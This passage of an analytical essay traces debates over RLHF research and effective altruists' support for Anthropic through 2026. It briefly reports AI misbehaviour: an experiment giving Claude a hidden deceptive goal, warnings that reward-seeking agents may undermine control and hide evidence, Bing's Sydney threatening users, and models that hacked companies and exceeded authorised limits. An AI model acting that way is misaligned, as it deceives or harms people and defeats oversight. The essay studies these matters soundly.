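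Ngo's evidence about Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, comes from the company's papers. The first described building a general assistant so that researchers could try to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The company's next assistant paper used RLHF, much as InstructGPT and Sparrow did. Ngo finds it absurd that Anthropic described building the predecessor of Claude, its main product, as tackling alignment directly.

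The outline of Ngo's history is well supported. Safety researchers played leading roles in the work behind all three companies' chatbots, and published it partly as safety research. His further claim, that many of them were rationalising what they wanted to do anyway, is much harder to show. His main evidence is that some of them called language models safer than DeepMind's reinforcement learning, then added reinforcement learning to language models. But training a chatbot on human ratings is very different from letting an agent learn by trial and error in a simulated world, and someone could sincerely fear only the second.

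### Whether others would have developed RLHF

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without the alignment team's help.

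Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said that in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which consisted largely of the same people. DeepMind had built Sparrow, but under Irving, who had also come from OpenAI's safety work. Schulman is also a poor example of an independent inventor, since he cared enough about safety to co-write an early paper on it with Amodei. Habryka thinks Schulman would have held back if Christiano had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubts it, because he thinks Schulman wanted to make useful things.

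Ngo makes a similar point about the whole field. People at each company could excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it, but the person most likely to do it was another alignment researcher with the same excuse. If they had all stopped, the work might not have been done.

Christiano is probably right that RLHF would have appeared eventually, since the idea is simple and the demand was enormous. But it could easily have taken another year or two, and his defence also depends on the delay being long enough for an early start to be useful. Habryka had noticed this tension in earlier arguments with people who worked on RLHF. They had told him that the work might well not happen without them, so he didn't think they could now dismiss its effect on capabilities as inevitable. A commenter on Ngo's post calls it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of one's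 work and treat the bad ones as inevitable.

Christiano replies that doing RLHF early let researchers start sooner on the harder methods meant to follow it. His argument is consistent, but he admits that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in an interesting way on a fairly small version of GPT-3, and they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. He considers this the best argument against the work's value, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

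### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Christiano also thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, made it easy to use, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model that imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

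Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This overstates RLHF's role, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model a good deal in between. A fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate good answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. OpenAI sold both to programmers in 2022. Christiano had seen tests that found a real but modest improvement from the first to the second, but OpenAI may have changed other things too, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. One commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

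Ngo cites OpenAI's InstructGPT result against Christiano. In that result, people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model. Ngo describes the larger model as having gone through supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. That comparison shows that training a model to follow instructions is very valuable, but not that RLHF does this much better than imitation. OpenAI's tests did favour RLHF over imitation in models of equal size, which supports a weaker version of Ngo's point. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suspects that the small model had partly learned the tastes of the people who judged it, and Ngo accepts that this could shrink the result considerably.

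In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Ngo treats Gwern's guess as a fact, which gives Sydney more weight as evidence than it deserves.

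A commenter suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers and does more to prevent bad ones, which fits most of this evidence. Christiano may well be right that a chatbot trained by imitation would have amazed people in 2022. But a company that offers a chatbot to millions of users has to care about its worst answers, and RLHF probably helped a lot with those.

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable, but could accept it once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI research. Habryka also worried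 that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other, which would make regulation harder.

Christiano thought that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI if ChatGPT hadn't, and OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, the release of ChatGPT could have sped up AI development by at most about Habryka's upper figure. The fifteen weeks don't limit the effect of RLHF, though, because OpenAI used it on GPT-4 as well. Christiano later guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also said that the stronger complaint was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

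### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that slowing AI down in this way wouldn't help much, because it would create an overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress, such as spare computing power or abilities that a model has but nobody has drawn out. He thought that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He wanted progress to be slow later, because he expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous.

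Suppose, as an invented example, that bigger computers make AI twice as capable every year, and that a new training method would make it four times as capable at once. If engineers use the method now, AI jumps while it is still weak and then improves steadily. If they wait three years, AI makes two years' progress in a single step, when that might be dangerous. In both cases it is 32 times as capable after three years. So using the method early makes AI more capable in the meantime but avoids a sudden jump later.

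The argument assumes that the early jump doesn't affect anything else. Suppose the jump excites investors, who buy so many computers that AI becomes three times as capable every year. After three years it is 108 times as capable, and it is still improving faster than it would have otherwise. The early jump has then made the dangerous period come sooner and pass more quickly.

Ngo thinks something like this happened. He argues that the most obvious model of progress is that earlier work lets people do more later, and one of Christiano's own best-known arguments was that AI would gradually speed up its own development. Ngo also complains that people chose whichever cause of progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other obstacle would keep things slow. They made this argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness until hardly any obstacles remained. The most plausible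 remaining obstacle was the supply of computer chips, but that has attracted heavy investment too. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025.

Ngo remembers Sam Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a hardware overhang. When he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more hardware, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

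One reader replied that Ngo had misread the argument as claiming that early work delays AGI. Its defenders always accepted that AGI would come sooner, and claimed only that progress would be slower once AI reached a dangerous level. Ngo had also said that the argument fails if AI can soon improve itself through better software alone, but the reader pointed out that even this would go more slowly on fewer computers. This is a good answer to Ngo's point, though the same reader conceded that the argument could fail if impressive AI attracts more investment in hardware.

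Another commenter defended the overhang argument by saying that the rush to buy hardware would have come whenever the race began, and would have been steeper if the race had begun later. That is possible, but nobody can test it. Still, a researcher who used the argument in 2020 wrongly assumed that an impressive chatbot wouldn't set off a large increase in spending on computers.

### What safety gained

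The same researchers also did a lot for safety. Christiano said that RLHF fixed basic faults that every language model has before such training, and that researchers have to solve the simple problems before they can study the hard ones. He rejected the complaint that RLHF hides faults without fixing them. He argued that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies without it would have used cruder fixes and would not have been forced to find deeper ones.

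Some of the work impressed its critics. When Christiano's team used RLHF to train models to summarise text, it also measured how far the training could go before the summaries got worse. Yudkowsky praised the researchers for expecting this failure and measuring it, which he called unprecedented at the time. Ngo said that learning of this moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He also admires the early work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, which tried to work out what happens inside a neural network. Christiano later started the group that became METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

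Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, gave the fullest reply to *What just happened?*. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if somebody showed that those choices had made things worse. But he thinks the world could easily be worse off. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they can help with safety research. He credits much of this to building AI from language models.

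Marks doesn't establish that safety research caused these advantages, and Ngo thinks most of them were luck. Ngo is also right that researchers have mostly not developed the harder methods that were the reason for starting with RLHF. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on them at OpenAI, and neither got very far. Anthropic later replaced many of the human judges with AI ones, which is cheaper but leaves open who checks the AI judges.

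In his statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, Christiano wrote that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He was writing about reinforcement learning in general, much of which rewards a model for completing a task and doesn't use human ratings. But he had warned from the beginning that RLHF wouldn't be enough, and companies adopted it much faster than anyone solved the problems he had in mind.

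### Whether anyone can separate alignment from capabilities

Marks also argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research is artificial. He expects that solving even the deepest alignment problems, not just getting models to follow instructions better, would make models more useful to buyers. Christiano compared avoiding such work to opposing improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful so that people vote against them.

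One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of the tests that safety researchers use, reported that scores on about half of the tests closely followed a model's general capabilities. Those tests included measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains. A higher score on such a test may only mean that the model is more capable. Scores on the other half didn't follow capabilities closely, so some safety work can be told apart from work that makes models more capable.

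Capabilities may also have been easier to advance, as a commenter on Ngo's earlier *What just happened?* post suggested. While models were weak, there was little dangerous behaviour to study and a lot of room to improve capabilities. If no strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, it isn't clear that the researchers made a mistake. But that would also be a reason to think the plan was never likely to work.

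Some people kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default. A few outsiders discovered that language models reason better if they write out their steps. They chose not to publicise this, and it became widely known more than a year later. One person who argued for silence now doubts that it made any difference and isn't sure they would want to do it again. A group in Prague withheld similar ideas in 2023. One of its members says the group got no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money for the next two years.

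Ngo has given up on the distinction and wants researchers to aim at deep scientific understanding instead. Another commenter, replying to Marks, proposed a simpler rule, which is to ask whether a company would soon have to solve the problem anyway. Companies already have good reason to fix the faults their customers see, so safety researchers add most by working on faults that customers don't notice. The 2017 experiments do fairly well by this rule, because no company then had a product that needed them. WebGPT does badly, because by 2021 OpenAI was already selling access to its language models and had its own reasons to want accurate answers.

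## Supporting Anthropic and working at AI companies, 2021 to 2026

At the beginning of 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They wanted a company that put safety first. Several of them had also fallen out with Sam Altman, who in their view let people who disagreed with him believe they had a say until it was too late. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that they were in a hurry. Their research on scaling implied that the best models would keep getting more expensive to train, so if they waited too long they might never catch up.

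### Investors, trustees and staff

People with EA ties supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested, according to Anthropic (2021). Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, $580 million in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees. Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues also took part. Vox reported that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, so these two rounds made up nearly half the total.

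Open Philanthropy had provided only about a fifth of OpenAI's early donations. Some of Anthropic's investors had no EA ties, and the people who had just built GPT-3 could probably have found money elsewhere. But before ChatGPT, few ordinary investors would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company that planned to focus on research. EA money probably helped Anthropic grow quickly, though it came as private investment, not Open Philanthropy grants.

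EAs also helped govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy represented the first-round investors on its board until 2024. In 2023 the company set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares pay no dividends and can't be sold. The shares let the trustees choose a growing number of directors, up to three of the five. The trustees own no other Anthropic stock, so they have no financial reason to put its share price ahead of safety. The first five trustees included Neil Buddy Shah, who had been managing director of GiveWell, Zachary Robinson, who then ran Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano. The movement's presence in the trust has since shrunk slightly, and Anthropic has added Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

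Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, but the company didn't announce it. Fortune (2025) noticed the change on his LinkedIn profile and learned that he would help develop safety strategy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that both Amodeis had distanced themselves from EA by then, but that other links remained. Ben Mann, another founder, published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

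Still, most of the staff are probably not EAs. More than 60 current and former employees have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Financial Times figures in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November 2026. Ties to EA are strongest among the founders and the people who supervise them.

### From near the frontier to the front

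Anthropic's founders had several reasons for thinking that people who feared powerful AI should build it. Jared Kaplan, one of them, told Vox that safety research was held up mainly by a lack of experiments on the most capable models. In one such experiment in 2023, Evan Hubinger was trying to give a version of Claude a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing helpful. He wanted to see whether RLHF would remove the deception. Studying deception requires a strong model because a weak one can't deceive anyone very well.

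Dario Amodei hoped for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors copy its precautions. A company with firsthand knowledge of the technology could also warn governments and advise them on laws.

These plans differ in how strong a model they need. Hubinger's experiment needs only a model close to the best, but competitors are more likely to copy a company that is beating them, and governments are more likely to consult it. In a 2022 interview, Amodei said Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead, building much bigger models than others, or adding to the excitement.

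Anthropic's behaviour at first fitted this. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and began releasing it only the following year, when the gap between it and public models had shrunk. It probably gave up a lot of investment by letting OpenAI go first. One LessWrong commenter wasn't sure the restraint had helped, and saw about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about Claude.

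The modest view didn't last. In a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than any then available, and said that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It was still mostly catching up in 2023 and 2024, although in October 2024 it became the first leading company to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. By early 2026 it was ahead. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February and a lead of several months. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026).

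Amodei had described an intention in 2022, not a formal promise. He now openly defends the opposite policy, saying he has learned repeatedly that the race to the top works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. He may be right, but some people had supported Anthropic because they thought it would follow close behind the leaders, and they ended up helping to create a company that others had to catch up with.

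### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed levels of dangerous capability and the precautions needed at each. In it, Anthropic formally promised to pause both development and release if it couldn't put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the policy's wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

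Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. It had promised to define its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's rules without publishing a definition of the fourth. A spokesperson said a later version of the policy had replaced that promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more open to scrutiny. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company also said that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of regulation. Karnofsky led the work on the new version of the *Responsible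 Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which replaces the old commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for safety work, and regular risk reports that outsiders will sometimes review. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

The argument against pausing alone is serious, but it was just as good in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and no law obliged them to stop. It had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that hadn't happened. A promise that holds only if competitors cooperate would have been reasonable, but few readers would have understood the 2023 policy that way. The 2023 commitment was also most likely to matter when capabilities were rising quickly and competitors were close behind, which was the situation when Anthropic gave it up.

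Within about a year of the policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, apparently influenced by Anthropic's example, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). GovAI adds that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies don't prove that Anthropic started a race to the top, because the companies were all under pressure from the same regulators.

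### The "moderate accelerationists" charge

A critic on the EA Forum argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start, rather than as a safety group that commercial pressure later corrupted. Most of them had worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 or scaling research, and had published enough for others to follow. Distrust of DeepMind had led to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of Altman had then led to the founding of Anthropic. Each time, people worried about safety had given the new company their money and labour.

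The critic also objected to Anthropic's politics. In 2024 the company opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. It cautiously supported the amended bill, which the governor vetoed. That November Anthropic partnered with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

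In the critic's view, scaling up GPT and founding Anthropic each brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for it. The evidence is much better for GPT than for Anthropic. OpenAI kept scaling after Anthropic's founders left, and ChatGPT set off the boom. Anthropic added another strong competitor, but it also took some of OpenAI's best researchers, which may have slowed OpenAI for a while. Nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

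The critic's essay also argued that Anthropic preferred to warn about dangers it could discuss at little risk to itself, and kept quiet about AI-driven surveillance in the United States because speaking up would endanger its business. But in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government punished it severely for refusing. That counts heavily against the critic's account of Anthropic's motives, though not against the argument about speed.

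### Two lists

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, asked what Anthropic really was and listed nine things that troubled him. Amodei replied at length, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published much of the exchange and summarised the rest. The table pairs Calvin's charges with Amodei's direct answers.

| Subject | Calvin's charge | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
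| Computing power | Anthropic has its own chip design team and has made deals for $500 billion of computing | This is ordinary business, and it began before the 2026 calls to slow down |
| Automated research | Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and Anthropic spends hugely on speeding up AI research | This too is ordinary business |
| Safety promises | Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | The company needs flexibility |
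| Hacking incidents | Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained them better than misaligned goals, then walked this back | The company could have handled it better |
| Racing | Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | The company could have handled it better |
| Legislation | Anthropic's draft bill would override important state laws and make it very hard for the government to block an AI system | The company could have handled it better |

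Amodei then gave his own list of steps that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill in the past year. He said the company had played a key role in passing SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version. In June 2026 he had also called for the government to have the power to block a model's release, which drew intense attacks.

The draft bill is hard to reconcile with that. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it a pretty reasonable bill. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise already before Congress, on the power to write new rules and to shut systems down in an emergency. He also saw a good reason for this, since a president who disliked a particular AI company might abuse such powers. Anthropic had more reason than most to worry about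 such abuse.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Cimino also promised to leave the states a clearer role. So the bill was a cautious version of Amodei's position rather than a contradiction of it. Anthropic also didn't always oppose regulation that would slow everyone down, although another critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says it was "consistently against" such regulation.

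Amodei cited Anthropic's long reports on its models and their risks as evidence of its openness. Those reports are unusually detailed, but the company decides what goes into them. In August 2026 members of Congress asked Anthropic for the logs of three incidents in which its models had hacked unsuspecting companies, according to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Three weeks later the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called Anthropic's answer insufficient. The company hadn't released the logs or said how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised limits.

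Amodei's best example is the Mythos delay. Anthropic first gave the Mythos models only to selected partners, so that the partners could repair their computer systems, and didn't offer them to everyone until June. He thinks this probably used up much of the company's lead. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But it doesn't address Calvin's complaint about internal use, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

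The rest of Amodei's list has no counterpart in Calvin's. It includes filters on biology questions so strict that competitors advertise looser ones, the quarrel with the Pentagon, support for limits on chip exports to China, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic also put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Amodei accepts that a cynic could find a selfish motive for each. Mowshowitz thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to act in several cases, though he doesn't suspect a scheme.

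Both lists can be accurate. Amodei shows that Anthropic makes sacrifices that an ordinary company wouldn't. Calvin asks whether it does enough, given that it thinks its product might cause a catastrophe, and "ordinary business" is a weak reply to that question. Using AI to speed up AI research is what people worried about losing control of AI fear most. Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

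### Advice on taking the jobs

Most EAs never had money to invest in Anthropic, but many could apply to work there. 80,000 Hours said in June 2023 that working at a leading AI company was an important option whose effects were complicated to assess. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and declined to choose between them. When a reader urged it to be more opinionated, a staff member answered that the organisation had no confident view. It thought broad progress in AI capabilities was probably harmful, but expected many jobs that advanced them, especially junior ones, to do no harm. For people early in their careers, it thought the skills and contacts they gained usually mattered more than the direct effects of their work.

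The events of the following year made 80,000 Hours more worried, as Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* The new version listed the turmoil at OpenAI among its concerns. The headline advice was still "it's complicated", but 80,000 Hours now said that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly served to help the company succeed and bring transformative AI closer. It advised readers to avoid such jobs, including those in sales, design, human resources and operations, unless they felt "awesome" about the company's leadership. It still recommended work on safety research, security against theft, and policies for releasing models safely.

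It also rejected the common excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. A company usually hires the applicant it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, the next person would probably do less harm. These companies are also evidently short of talented people, since they pay so much and hire so fast.

The case for the safety jobs is fairly strong. Researchers inside a company can study its newest models, and the people who write its safety rules can talk to those who must follow them. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk overall even when it speeds up AI. Those who want a pause tend to disagree, because they think nobody should speed up AI until there is a plan to make it safe. One LessWrong commenter thought Anthropic might do more damage than OpenAI in this respect, because it attracts people who care about extinction and gives them reasons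 to stay quiet.

The revised advice still leaves readers with a difficult judgement about which companies to trust. 80,000 Hours recommends judging companies by actions that require sacrifice rather than by what they or their employees say, and Amodei would like people to judge Anthropic the same way. At the time, 80,000 Hours cited a ranking that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks. A reader who took a job at Anthropic because of its promise to pause would have had to reconsider in February 2026, perhaps while holding a large block of unsold shares.

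### Shares, gifts and independent judgement

80,000 Hours had warned about "golden handcuffs". Pay at AI companies is high and often rises with length of service, so some employees stay longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours also warned that people tend to absorb the opinions of those around them, and advised readers to keep friends outside the company.

The sums have grown since then. In May 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion. It was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most of its employees stood to gain from a rise in the company's value, but one researcher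 who resigned that September, after four months, told Axios that he did not, because he had left before any of his shares vested.

Many of them plan to give a lot of the money away. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though the pledge isn't legally binding. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites other estimates from TechCrunch of about $23 billion in staff pledges and about $53 billion in matching gifts from the company.

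Generosity on this scale makes personal greed a less likely motive, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that a long-serving employee gives. Someone who pledges $1 million of stock can expect charities to receive $4 million, and if the share price halves before the gift, charities receive $2 million less. An employee who wants to buy malaria nets has as much reason to hope for a high share price as one who wants to spend the money on themselves, and may find that hope easier to justify. The company's public benefit fund has a similar incentive, because its stake can grow if Anthropic's value rises far enough.

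The conflict is most serious when the money goes to groups that judge AI companies. Anthropic's new scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the groups that might review the company. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has also turned down other donations. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

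The funders and advisers also have ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder and that Karnofsky's family has a stake in the companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove that, since a funder could honestly think her approach won't work. But outsiders can't easily tell whether self-interest has shaped that opinion, and sometimes the person who holds it can't either.

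The money can distort the field even if everyone acts in good faith. An employee who thinks Anthropic is doing good will naturally give to groups that test models or improve safety policies, and see less point in funding groups that want the company to stop. The favoured groups can then hire more people and publish more, and their opinions come to look like the consensus. Anthropic's hiring adds to the effect, because people who think nobody should build the kind of AI Anthropic builds rarely apply to work there.

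Several things could limit Anthropic's influence over the work its employees fund. Governments and older foundations now pay for some AI safety work, and the employees don't all think alike. Much of their money may also go to global health, where Anthropic has little stake in the findings. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of EA, expects the staff to mostly keep their pledges and would be glad to see them spend the money on improving their own industry. He also warns that any group will struggle to hold its own funders to account.

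A contributor to the EA Forum has proposed a way to test the worry. If it is justified, then within five years Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the money comes from outside the industry, and some of it pays for findings that force Anthropic to change course, the worry was misplaced. It's too early to tell, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

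## Quiet policy work or a public call to stop, 2022 to early 2026

Investing in Anthropic, or taking a job there, made the most sense to people who thought someone would build AGI no matter what they did. That belief was common in EA, and it made campaigning for a slowdown look like a waste of effort. Until late 2022, the movement's AI specialists argued about how to make AI safe and who should build it, but rarely about whether to ask anyone to stop.

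### Why hardly anyone argued for a slowdown

Some of the reluctance was personal, because many safety researchers were friends with people who were building AI and hoped those friends would listen when it mattered. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that a push for regulation would fail because voters and politicians like new technology, and that it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Yudkowsky had also worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading companies.

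People also expected American campaigners to slow mostly American companies, especially the careful ones, which would leave China or someone reckless in the lead. An agreement with China seemed out of reach, and so did persuading the public, since even computer science professors were hard to convince.

Publicity had also backfired before, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, says the field worked behind closed doors partly for fear of setting off a race, and grants that the fear wasn't paranoid.

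### Katja Grace's essay

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts saw a double standard in people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious. Grace wasn't sure that slowing AI was right, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that hardly anyone had done the thinking needed to rule it out.

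She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, among them nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. In most of these cases, though, a regulator could already block the technology or the potential profits were small, and neither was true of AI in 2022.

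Her reply about China used a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is some chance *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than the zero each gets if neither builds once *p* passes 45%. If the rival builds, a player who holds back loses 10 whether or not the disaster happens, while a player who also builds loses 1 + 10*p* on average.

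| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Over 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the top row is an arms race. Grace invented the payoffs, and stressed that human extinction is much worse than they imply. If the disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, so even someone with Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of the risk, just over 10%, should hold back if the rival does. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. In reality a second builder probably makes both sides hurry. Still, the game shows why Grace and those who wanted to race failed to address each other's arguments. They assumed that China would build regardless, and she was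 asking whether anyone had tried to find out. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied seemed much like Americans.

She was least patient with the idea that asking for caution would betray friends at AI companies. Surveys suggested that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%, so many of those friends might welcome caution. She thought that if they punished safety people for speaking up, that would be a reason to be afraid, but it wouldn't show that speaking up was disloyal.

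### The letter of March 2023

Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signature count on the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eventually reached 31,810.

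The request was modest. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and systems already in use could continue. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing an illegal data centre. Musk had set up an AI company, xAI, that month.

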